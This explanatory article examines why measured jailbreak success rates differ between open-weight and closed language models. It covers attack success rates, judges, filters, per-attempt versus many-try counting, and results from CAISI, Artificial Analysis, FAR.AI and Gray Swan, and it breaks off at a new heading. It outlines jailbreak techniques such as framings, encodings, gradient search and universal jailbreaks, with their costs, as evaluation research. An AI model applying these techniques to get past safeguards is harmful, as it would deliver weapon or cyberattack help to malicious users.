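# What the gap between open and closed model jailbreak rates measures

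## What does an attack success rate record on an open and on a closed model?

A jailbreak is an input designed to make an AI model give help that it would normally refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. Developers train large language models (programs that answer text prompts with text) to refuse such requests, and researchers usually use the attack success rate (ASR) to measure how often an attacker gets past the refusal. Published tests usually find a lower ASR on closed models, which people can reach only through a company's service, than on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Closed models may be better at resisting attack, but the lower ASR doesn't establish this, because tests of open and closed models often attack quite different things.

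### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Its examples include Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers don't release the training code and data.

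"Closed" covers a wider range. Bengio and colleagues note that people often use it for models that nobody outside the company can use, models inside a single application, models that customers can call from their own software through an API (a programming interface), and even models that customers can train further through the API. In a jailbreak test, a closed model is one that the tester can reach only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host.

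The access path is the service through which a tester reaches a model, and it can vary even when the model's weights are open. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models on the servers of a hosting company, Together AI, rather than on their own machines. A host can add filters around an open-weight model too.

### Counting successes

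An ASR is a fraction whose denominator can be the number of attempts or the number of harmful goals. Suppose a tester tries three attacks on each of 100 harmful goals, and 45 of the 300 attempts succeed. The ASR per attempt is 15%. If those 45 successes fall on 30 different goals, a tester who counts goals will report 30%. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides by attempts, so a goal attacked in several ways is counted several times. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, calculate a separate ASR for each attack and divide by the number of harmful goals.

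A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, decides which responses count as jailbreaks. The red-team study used a panel of five judges and required four votes for a confirmed jailbreak. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 400 responses that people had already labelled. A rule that matched set wording agreed with the human labels 67% of the time and flagged 40% of the harmless responses as jailbreaks. GPT-4-turbo agreed 93.5% of the time and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless ones.

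Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the target's answers, which usually makes it stronger and more expensive. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of closed flagship models by the research organisation FAR.AI, used only static attacks because of the cost. The test was for universal jailbreaks, meaning single jailbreaks with an ASR above 75% on harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

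### One request, two routes

Take a request for help with a cyberattack, wrapped in a jailbreak, and send it to a typical hosted service.

1. The service checks the account. The company can see which customer sent the request, and it can cut off customers whose past use looks malicious.
2. The service puts a system prompt in front of the request: standing instructions that the model treats as more authoritative than the user's text.
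3. An input filter, which is a classifier separate from the main model, screens the request. If the filter flags it, the service returns a block message and the model never receives the request.
4. The model writes a reply, which may be a refusal. Some services also monitor the model's internal activity or its written reasoning at this point.
5. An output filter screens the reply and can withhold it.
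6. The user receives an answer, a refusal or a block message.

The deployment stack is everything between the user and the answer. Real services drop some of its stages or arrange them differently. Outsiders often cannot tell which stages are in place because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

To run the same kind of model locally, the tester downloads the weights, loads them on a rented or private machine and types in the request. Nobody checks an account. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of tools for testing open-weight models, points out that access rules cannot apply to weights that everyone already has. The tester writes the system prompt or leaves it empty. Unless the tester installs filters, the only protection against a harmful answer is whatever the developer trained into the weights.

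Xin and colleagues write the difference as a formula. For a prompt P, the usual laboratory test scores the output LLM(P). A deployed system that filters both prompts and replies produces Filter(LLM(Filter(P))), and the attack succeeds only if the input filter passes the prompt, the output filter passes the reply, and the judge finds that the reply serves the harmful goal.

Some invented numbers show what this does to an ASR. A tester sends 100 jailbreak prompts to the hosted service. The input filter blocks 40. The model refuses 45 of the remaining 60 and answers 15 harmfully, and the output filter withholds 9 of those answers. Six get through, so the ASR is 6%. The tester then runs identical weights locally with the same 100 prompts. If the model refuses three quarters of them, as it did before, the ASR is 25%. Nothing about the model has changed. (The assumption of a constant refusal rate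 is generous: the prompts that a filter catches may be easier or harder for the model to refuse than the rest.)

For both open and closed models, a results table would normally list the attack success rate next to the model's name. The judge scores the final output, so a block, a refusal and a withheld answer all count as a failed attack. Timm and colleagues say that their results for closed models measure the provider's defences and the safety training together, and that companies hosting a model usually add layers beyond its training. Maple and colleagues designed their benchmark to accept either a bare model or a larger system with guardrails, and they expect the systems with guardrails to do better.

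### Model-level and system-level safeguards

Model-level safeguards are refusal behaviour trained into the model's parameters, so they come with the weights wherever someone runs them. System-level safeguards are protections outside the model's trained behaviour, such as filters, monitors, routing to a different model and account bans. The service's operator runs these, so they do not come with the weights.

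OpenAI made the same distinction when it released open weights. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company used the name "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems. It warns that some of them will need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in OpenAI's own products, and notes that OpenAI cannot add mitigations or revoke access once the weights are out. An ASR for gpt-oss on a private machine therefore doesn't cover the same things as an ASR for a GPT model on OpenAI's service, even though OpenAI trained both models.

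A low ASR can come from the model itself or from a provider's filter. *ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) traced which layer first stopped each attack in a set of AI pipelines. The attacks were prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that a model reads, and they counted as successful if a harmless marker phrase appeared in the final answer. Jailbreaks are a different kind of attack, but the same method of counting applies to them. In 90 attacks through tool outputs and stored memory, GPT-5 on Microsoft's Azure cloud had an ASR of zero. Azure's filter stopped 54 of the attacks and the model handled the other 36. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model running locally, also had an ASR of zero, but each handled all 90 attacks without a provider filter.

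Hosted systems also change over time, whereas downloaded weights stay the same. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the same encyclopedia passages to OpenAI's and DeepSeek's services. GPT-4.1's refusals of material related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, one of several unannounced shifts they detected. They tested ordinary texts, not jailbreaks, but a closed model's ASR can drift in the same way, so it describes the model only at the time of measurement.

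### An early comparison

*EasyJailbreak* had already reported in March 2024 that closed models do better. Zhou and colleagues ran 11 published attack methods against 10 models, using a common set of harmful requests and GPT-4-turbo as the judge. The two closed models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, had average ASRs of 57% and 33%, or 45% together. The reported average for the eight open models was 66%, though the rows of the results table average 67%. All ten models are now several generations old, so the numbers are of historical interest, and the pattern in them is more useful.

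The open models ranged from 31% to 88%, a much wider spread than the 21-point gap between the two groups. The two lowest rates among them, 31% and 37%, came from versions of Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-4's rate fell between those two. Without the Llama 2 models, the open average would have been 78%. So in the first half of 2024, an open-weight model could be about as resistant as the best closed model on the list, and much of the apparent gap depended on which open models the testers had picked.

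Even the tie between Llama 2 and GPT-4 comes apart on inspection. Six of the attacks relied on hand-written framings or on unusual languages and encodings, and five used automated procedures to search for a prompt that works. Averaging the results of Zhou and colleagues by type gives this:

| Average ASR | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 attacks | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| Six framing, language and encoding attacks | 51% | 26% | 27% |
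| Five automated search attacks | 12% | 37% | 48% |

GPT-4 was more vulnerable than Llama 2 to one family of attacks and much less vulnerable to the other, but neither result is straightforward evidence about safety training. Translating requests into less common languages worked 63% of the time on GPT-4 and almost never on Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to Llama 2's poor command of those languages, since a model can't comply with a request it can't follow. One of the search attacks needs the model's gradients, which can be computed only with access to the weights. It scored 46% on both Llama 2 models and 0% on GPT-4, whose weights outside testers don't have. The results also give a single ASR for each pairing of model and attack, with no separate count of anything OpenAI's service may have blocked before or after the model.

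### Four candidate explanations

Closed models may be better trained. Their developers may do more to teach refusal, or do more adversarial training, in which they attack the model themselves and train it on the failures. If better training explains the gap, the gap should remain when a tester compares the models with every filter off, but outsiders can rarely turn off a closed model's filters.

Filters and other system-level safeguards may explain the difference in attack success rates. The closed model's rate would then measure the model together with its safeguards, while the open model's rate would measure the model alone. If so, adding comparable filters to the open model or removing them from the closed one should shrink the difference.

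Attacks may also fail to transfer between models. In a direct attack, the attacker develops the attack against the system on which it is scored. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops it against a different model, the surrogate, and the tester then tries it on the target. Open weights allow every kind of direct attack, including those that need gradients, whereas gradient-based attacks on a closed model have to start from a surrogate. Maple and colleagues observe that attacks optimised against one model or model family do not always work well on others, so a low ASR could reflect an attack that is poorly suited to the target.

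Two published success rates may also come from tests with different harmful goals, numbers of tries, model settings or judges. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce some of the success rates reported in the original papers for the attacks they used, and one reason they give is that the field has no standard definition of success. Some papers count any response that is not a refusal as a success. Others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or a response that fulfils the harmful purpose.

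These explanations can all apply to one test, and their separate effects need not sum to the total effect, because safeguards overlap. Hossain and colleagues ran 90 tool and memory attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and recorded an ASR of zero both with and without a filter. The model handled all 90 by itself when there was no filter, but when they added their own, it stopped every attack before the model had to handle any.

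## How large is the gap, and what was switched on in each test?

The widest gaps come from tests of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights. Fortune reported in February 2025 that Cisco, a networking company, had measured an ASR of 100% for DeepSeek's R1 and 26% for OpenAI's closed o1-preview. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found an even wider gap when it put overtly malicious requests to several models using a common jailbreaking technique. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model tested, responded to 94% of the requests, while US reference models responded to 8%.

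Gaps of 74 and 86 points are much larger than the 21-point gap in the *EasyJailbreak* averages from 2024. But readers can't tell from the percentages alone which protections were active in each test. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the models from local weights instead of using the vendors' APIs. If so, DeepSeek's models had none of the protections that DeepSeek may run on its own service.

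Three tests from 2026 have fuller descriptions of their set-up. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares Chinese open-weight models with closed American ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that covers both open and closed models. Timm and colleagues tested only closed models for FAR.AI's leaderboard, so their results are a useful check on how much closed models have in common.

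| Test | Models | Access path | Safeguards active | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1-0528; US reference models | DeepSeek: local weights, according to Ticong. US models: not given in the announcement | DeepSeek: apparently training only. US models: not given in the announcement | A common jailbreaking technique | 94% of malicious requests answered, against 8% |
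| CAISI, July 2026 | Open: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6. Closed: Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Open: self-hosted. Closed: API | Open: training only. Closed: training and system-level safeguards | For cyber, the best of 30 public jailbreaks for each model; also plain requests | GLM-5.2: low compliance on malicious cyber requests, no refusals on ten exploit tasks, more compliance than US models in biology |
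| Artificial Analysis, December 2026 | 56 open and closed models | Open: run locally. Closed: the developer's own endpoint | Open: no safety classifiers. Closed: whatever the endpoint applies | Common adversarial techniques, in one of five evaluations | A composite of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so not an ASR |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Closed: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 | Developers' APIs | Training and the provider's defences | 1,000 random and 500 expert-built static attacks | Universal jailbreaks, random and expert: Claude 0 and 0, GPT 0 and 0, Gemini 18 and 231, Grok 63 and 385 |

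### The US models behind the 8%

CAISI's 2025 evaluation covered four US models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, the US models were not all closed. NIST's announcement doesn't identify the reference models in the jailbreak test. If gpt-oss was one of them, the test was not purely a comparison of open and closed models.

If gpt-oss was included and 8% is a plain average over all four models, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss can't have scored above 32% even if the other three scored 0%. If the average covers fewer models, its maximum is lower. An open-weight model would then have resisted the attack far better than R1-0528, and most of the gap would be between two developers of open weights. If CAISI left gpt-oss out, the test probably compared DeepSeek's bare weights with hosted services, and filters could account for much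 of the difference or very little of it.

Ticong's article doesn't settle this. Its statement about local weights seems to cover every model in the test, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of GPT-5 or Opus 4, so it can only apply to DeepSeek's models and perhaps gpt-oss. The article also gives ranges of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek and 5 to 12% for the US models. If the second range covers all four US models, gpt-oss was at 12% or below. That's far from certain, because the 94% in NIST's announcement falls just outside the DeepSeek range, and the two sets of figures may not measure quite the same thing.

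In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes models without refusals, calls CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He objects that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama or Mistral. That would be a good objection if the reference models didn't include gpt-oss, which is also open. Hartford overlooks this, although the same essay describes gpt-oss-120b as very easy to jailbreak, without giving a measurement. Hartford attributes DeepSeek's result to cheaper safety training, and also argues that open models generally have fewer safety layers than proprietary ones. Either could produce the 94%, and the published comparison can't separate them.

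Using a common technique may also have favoured the hosted models. Timm and colleagues expect prompts copied word for word from public sources to do worse, because providers patch attacks that circulate widely. A company can quickly patch its own service, but it can't patch weights that someone has already downloaded.

DeepSeek's models also differ widely from one another. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports jailbreak ASRs of 9.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45.3% for its variant DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, averaged over six categories of harm. Without a jailbreak, the rates were 0.3% and 11.7%. These rates aren't comparable with CAISI's 94% because the requests and attacks were different. But the 36-point difference between two variants of one model, in one test, is larger than the open-closed gap in *EasyJailbreak*. The choice of which variant represents open models therefore determines much of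 a study's result.

### CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly known as Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and published its assessment in July. An appendix lists each model's configuration, which makes this the best-documented of the comparisons between open and closed models.

CAISI accessed Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through cloud APIs. For the safeguard tests, it used Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the public gets them, with system-level safeguards on, including any classifiers the developer had set up for particular domains. CAISI downloaded the weights of the Z.ai and DeepSeek models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It added no system-level safeguards to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6, to match what someone would have after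 setting up the model themselves.

CAISI didn't test the models through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own APIs, or through those of any other company that hosts them. It warns that such tests might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. So the assessment doesn't establish how GLM-5.2 behaves for Z.ai's customers. CAISI ran the same compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to use, but it couldn't copy any filters Z.ai may have around them.

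CAISI compared closed models that had both trained refusals and system-level safeguards with open models that had only trained refusals. This is a reasonable way to compare the models people can actually use, but a poor way to compare training. CAISI also had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the system-level safeguards disabled, which it used to measure capabilities because refusals would have interfered. It could have compared trained refusals alone by running the jailbreak tests on those versions too, but its published safeguard results come only from the versions with the protections on.

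#### Cyber requests

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with offensive cyber operations, such as planning an attack or evading common defences. Each request clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI first sent them without a jailbreak. It then tried 30 public jailbreaks and reported the most effective one for each model, which favours the attacker. A grading model decided which responses fully complied.

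GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests under both conditions. The best jailbreak also tended to reduce the relevant detail in its answers, so even when the jailbreak changed the reply, the attacker often learned less. CAISI calls the model moderately robust to public jailbreaks. There was no filter, so on these requests the resistance came from the model itself. Ten months earlier, R1-0528 had answered 94% of malicious requests. Although CAISI used different attacks, the two results suggest that open weights don't imply a high ASR.

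The result was quite different when CAISI dropped the malicious wording. CAISI ran ten tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and has to build a working exploit. It counted how many messages each model completed before it refused or a safeguard blocked it, up to a limit of 300. GLM-5.2 never refused. Kimi K3 scored above GLM-5.2 in preliminary cyber tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute. NIST similarly reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations.

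GLM-5.2 gave this help without a jailbreak. CAISI interprets this to mean that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent assistance with offensive work unless the request is openly malicious. Security professionals build exploits for legitimate reasons, so a developer may have decided to allow it. A test that counts only refusals that a jailbreak overcame will miss the difference between a model that permits this work and a service that blocks it. Someone could use the same assessment to describe GLM-5.2 as strong or weak at preventing cyber misuse, depending on which of the two tests they quoted.

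#### Biology requests

GLM-5.2 complied with more of CAISI's sensitive biology queries than the US models did, and in more detail, though it complied less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and detail but did not check whether the answers were accurate.

The biology gap appeared both with and without a jailbreak. A model that answers a question when asked plainly will usually answer it under a jailbreak too, so the jailbreak rate includes answers that the attack didn't cause. At least part of the gap is therefore a difference in what each system refuses without a jailbreak. Trained refusals could produce that difference, and so could the biology classifiers that closed providers run, which CAISI had on in its test.

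The drift that Dai and colleagues found in hosted services also appears in biology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of a 542-prompt biology benchmark on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most models' scores barely moved, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to about 57%. Because those prompts were harmless, the rise doesn't show that the model became easier to jailbreak.

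None of CAISI's tests changed the models' training. CAISI therefore treats its open-weight results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse these models, since anyone who hosts the weights can also remove the refusals.

### Testing as a motivated actor would

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. It made the same basic choice as CAISI, evaluating proprietary models on first-party endpoints (the developer's own service) and running open-weight models locally without safety classification systems. It says it did this to simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model.

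Someone who wants help with a weapon and has the hardware to run an open model has no reason to install a filter or use a host that has one, but they can't remove the filters from a closed model. Testing the open model without filters and the closed model with them is therefore correct if the question is what a determined person can get from each. Adding a filter to the open model would understate how much harmful help that person could get from it.

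But the index is also meant to help users and decision-makers choose models for their own use. A hospital or bank that adopts an open-weight model is not a motivated attacker. It controls the deployment and can put classifiers around the model, so its system may resist jailbreaks better than the index suggests. A buyer who reads the score as a property of the weights will probably underestimate how well a carefully built product using them can resist jailbreaks.

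The simulation is also rather mild, because a motivated attacker could remove the refusals from the weights as well as leave out the filter. An index of what that attacker could obtain would put most open models near zero, with hardly any difference between them. Artificial Analysis leaves the training alone, which keeps the differences between open models visible but represents only an attacker who downloads a model and doesn't modify it.

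The index's overall score is a weighted mean of two rates, not an ASR. The rates are the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, which gets more weight, and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which tests whether a model still refuses a request that uses a common jailbreak.

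The lack of classifiers can therefore raise or lower an open model's score. The model loses points on harmful requests that a filter would have caught, but it doesn't lose points on harmless requests that a filter would have blocked by mistake. A closed model with an aggressive filter can lose points on those harmless requests. Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out topics where the right response is a matter of judgment, so a low score is hard to attribute to a difference in values. The company also looks at whether refusals came from the API or the model, which would help separate the effect of filters from the model's own behavior.

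### Four closed models with very different results

Closed models differ widely in robustness on the FAR.AI leaderboard. In the summer of 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on four companies' flagship models through each company's own API. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but hundreds for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5.

Timm and colleagues assembled the attacks from 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Of these, 23 were ways of framing the harmful request, and the rest were additions, such as a persona or an encoding, that could be combined with a framing. There are more than 100 million valid combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems in order to test them) put together another 500 by hand, without tuning them to any particular model.

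The study used 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Testing every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the attacks went through three rounds, separately for each model and domain.

1. Each attack faced 8 goals in the domain and had to succeed on at least 4.
2. The survivors faced 24 new goals and had to succeed on at least half.
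3. Whatever was left ran on all 72 goals and counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

The early rounds probably discarded few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance of passing the first round, assuming the goals are independent.

Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-built attacks, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had none either. The automated judges missed real jailbreaks much more often than they flagged false ones, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably a little low. No plausible judging error would close a gap this large, though zeros from static attacks don't prove that the other models are secure.

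Grok 4.5 sometimes complied without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues sent each plain request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies complied. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technically specific requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Claude answered none.

#### Where the services blocked requests

In the same runs, Timm and colleagues recorded how often the API rejected a plain request before the model generated anything. They report this separately for two sets of goals, and averaging the two gives these rates:

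| Plain requests blocked at the API | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 88% | 100% |

The four services clearly had different safeguards switched on. Biology is the only domain where all four blocked most requests, and the only one where the random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini or Grok. The expert-built attacks also yielded none for Grok 4.5 in biology, though they had yielded ten for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so. This looks a lot like the effect of a biology filter, but it's a correlation across a handful of models, and the developers may also have trained harder on biology.

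GPT-5.6 Sol's API let through nearly all the plain chemical requests and most of those on explosives, yet no attack was universal in either domain. Blocking requests at the API therefore can't fully explain the gap. A later safeguard, whether trained refusal, a monitor or an output filter, must have kept attacks from being universal. The plain requests give no information about Claude Fable 5's training, because the API blocked all of them before they reached the model. Grok's API blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests, but universal jailbreaks still worked in that domain, so a filter that catches some plain requests may not do much against disguised ones.

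#### What a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's best-known result is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's own summary, gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models, a difference it describes as more than a hundredfold. The technical report adds a figure of $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on random attacks against a model, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues point out that a real attacker needs only one, and that ten minor variants of a single trick shouldn't count as ten discoveries. So they also calculate what an attacker should expect to spend before finding the first, which is roughly

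cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one succeeds.

The imagined attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and runs the full test of 103 requests only on those that pass. The formula raises the cost when the successful attacks closely resemble each other.

By this measure, Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206 to break, depending on the domain, and Gemini between $307 and $581, leaving out biology, where the search found nothing. Using the fuller formula instead of the simple average changes the order of the domains but not of the models. The summary names cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, based on the simple average, but under the fuller formula it is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206.

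For the strongest models, Timm and colleagues report a minimum cost of $14,200. No attack succeeded, so their formula would have required dividing by zero, and they used a statistical limit instead. If none of *n* random candidates works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* would. A larger test with the same outcome would have produced a larger minimum, so the figure partly reflects how much FAR.AI was willing to spend.

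Dividing $14,200 by the headline averages gives a ratio of about 245 for Grok and 51 for Gemini. The fuller formula gives 69 to 139 for Grok and 24 to 46 for Gemini. "Over a hundredfold" is therefore fair for Grok on most ways of counting and too high for Gemini, though the true ratios could be much larger. The summary's claim that $58 was enough for an attack that worked across every domain tested is also too strong. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreak in biology.

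The leaderboard has no open-weight models, so these results don't measure an open-closed gap. They do show that the size of any such gap depends on which closed model is used for the comparison. An open model with a few universal jailbreaks would look very bad next to Claude Fable 5 and fairly good next to Grok 4.5.

Newer closed models also differ from one another, though the differences look small when measured per attempt. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. As of early December 2026, the rates for help with chemical weapons were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons they were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. In a public contest that Gray Swan held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts on models whose names they couldn't see,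 and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An attack that works on 6% of requests would not pass FAR.AI's first round, so a model can have a measurable break rate in Gray Swan's tests and no universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's. The tracker's front page lists the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models as closed-weight but doesn't describe the service or filters used in measuring each rate.

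## When can two attack success rates be compared?

FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks, Gray Swan reports a success rate per attempt, and CAISI takes the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model. All three measure how easily people can jailbreak a model, but subtracting one result from another would be meaningless. Two percentages can be just as hard to compare even when both are called ASR. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set out when a difference between two ASRs is good evidence that one system is safer than another, and argue that many published comparisons don't meet those conditions.

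### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose 65% of the patients in a trial survive three years on a new drug and 40% survive on the old one. Doctors use these numbers to estimate how future patients will do. In the same way, a tester uses the ASR from particular attacks to estimate how likely attacks of that kind are to succeed.

That probability depends on three choices, which Chouldechova and colleagues together call a probabilistic threat model:

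- **Success criteria:** which responses count as harmful help, as a perfect judge would decide it.
- **Goal distribution:** which harmful requests attackers make, and how often they make each one.
- **Conditions:** everything else about the attack, such as the attacker's access and resources, and whether they developed the attack on the target or on another model.

Testers measure attack success with an imperfect judge and a list of prompts that stands in for the full range of attackers' goals. They also have to choose a rule for scoring several attempts at one goal as a single success or failure.

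Two attack success rates can be soundly compared only if the probabilities they estimate are worth comparing, a condition Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this condition. Each rate must also measure its probability accurately, which is called measurement validity. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't fix a failure of either condition.

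Whether two attack success rates can be compared depends on what the comparison is meant to show. CAISI's comparison of hosted American models with the bare weights of Chinese models makes sense as a measure of what people can get from each, but not of whose training works better.

Using the same procedure on both systems doesn't guarantee that their attack success rates can be compared. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French to measure the same thing. An unchanged public test also stops being valid for a new model if the developer has trained the model on the test questions.

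None of this applies to red-teaming that only looks for examples. One confirmed jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, even without an attack success rate or a second model for comparison.

### One try or many

Take an attack with a 10% chance of success on each independent try. A tester who tries once per goal will report an ASR of about 10%. A tester who makes 50 tries per goal and counts the goal as achieved if any of them works will report

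1 − 0.9^50 ≈ 99.5%.

The model and the attack are the same in both tests. But the jump to 99.5% assumes that every goal has the same 10% chance, and an average of 10% can arise in other ways:

| Chance of success on each try | ASR with one try | ASR with 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% for every goal | 10% | 99.5% |
| 20% for half the goals, zero for the rest | 10% | 50% |
| 100% for a tenth of the goals, zero for the rest | 10% | 10% |

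So a one-try ASR can't be converted into a 50-try ASR without results for each goal, which papers rarely publish.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues' method, which changes the settings that control how the model picks its words, reportedly succeeded on 89% of goals against Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established automated attack. They generated 392 responses for each goal, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. The established attack got only one response per goal. An attack with just a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time.

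To see how much the settings themselves mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 49 responses per goal under every setting. The one-try ASR stayed near 20% under nearly every setting, but the ASR that counted at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, the setting that makes word choice more random. Higher temperatures made many goals less likely to succeed, but gave a small chance to others that previously had almost no chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-try average, but the small chances added up over 49 tries.

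Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, each allowed about 50 tries, with plain requests that got one try. On Llama 2 7B, plain requests had an ASR of 31% and the best jailbreak had 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues later gave the plain requests 50 tries at a high temperature, and the requests succeeded on 83% of goals. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the remaining five-point difference doesn't mean much.

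The number of tries matters when comparing open and closed models because attackers can retry more freely on open ones. Someone running downloaded weights can choose any temperature and try as many times as they like. A hosted service can restrict the settings, charge for each request and ban the account. Testing both models with one try each therefore probably understates the difference in what a patient attacker could get from them. Allowing 50 tries on the open model and one on the closed model would produce a gap even if the models were identical.

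A tester can also set a stricter standard by requiring the same jailbreak to work repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found that ASRs fell by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak had to succeed on more than one attempt. The single-success rate is more relevant to an attacker who needs one answer, and the repeated-success rate to someone who needs dependable help through a long project.

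The ASR of the best single jailbreak can understate how often an attacker would succeed by trying several. If three jailbreaks each work on a different third of the goals, each has an ASR of 33%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on every goal. CAISI's cyber test reported the best single jailbreak of 30 for each model, so its figures are a minimum for an attacker who tries all 30. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) found that, in two families of attack, the best version of each attack missed prompts that other versions could break, so a developer who patches only that version would leave those prompts exposed.

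### Prompts that aren't harmful and judges that make mistakes

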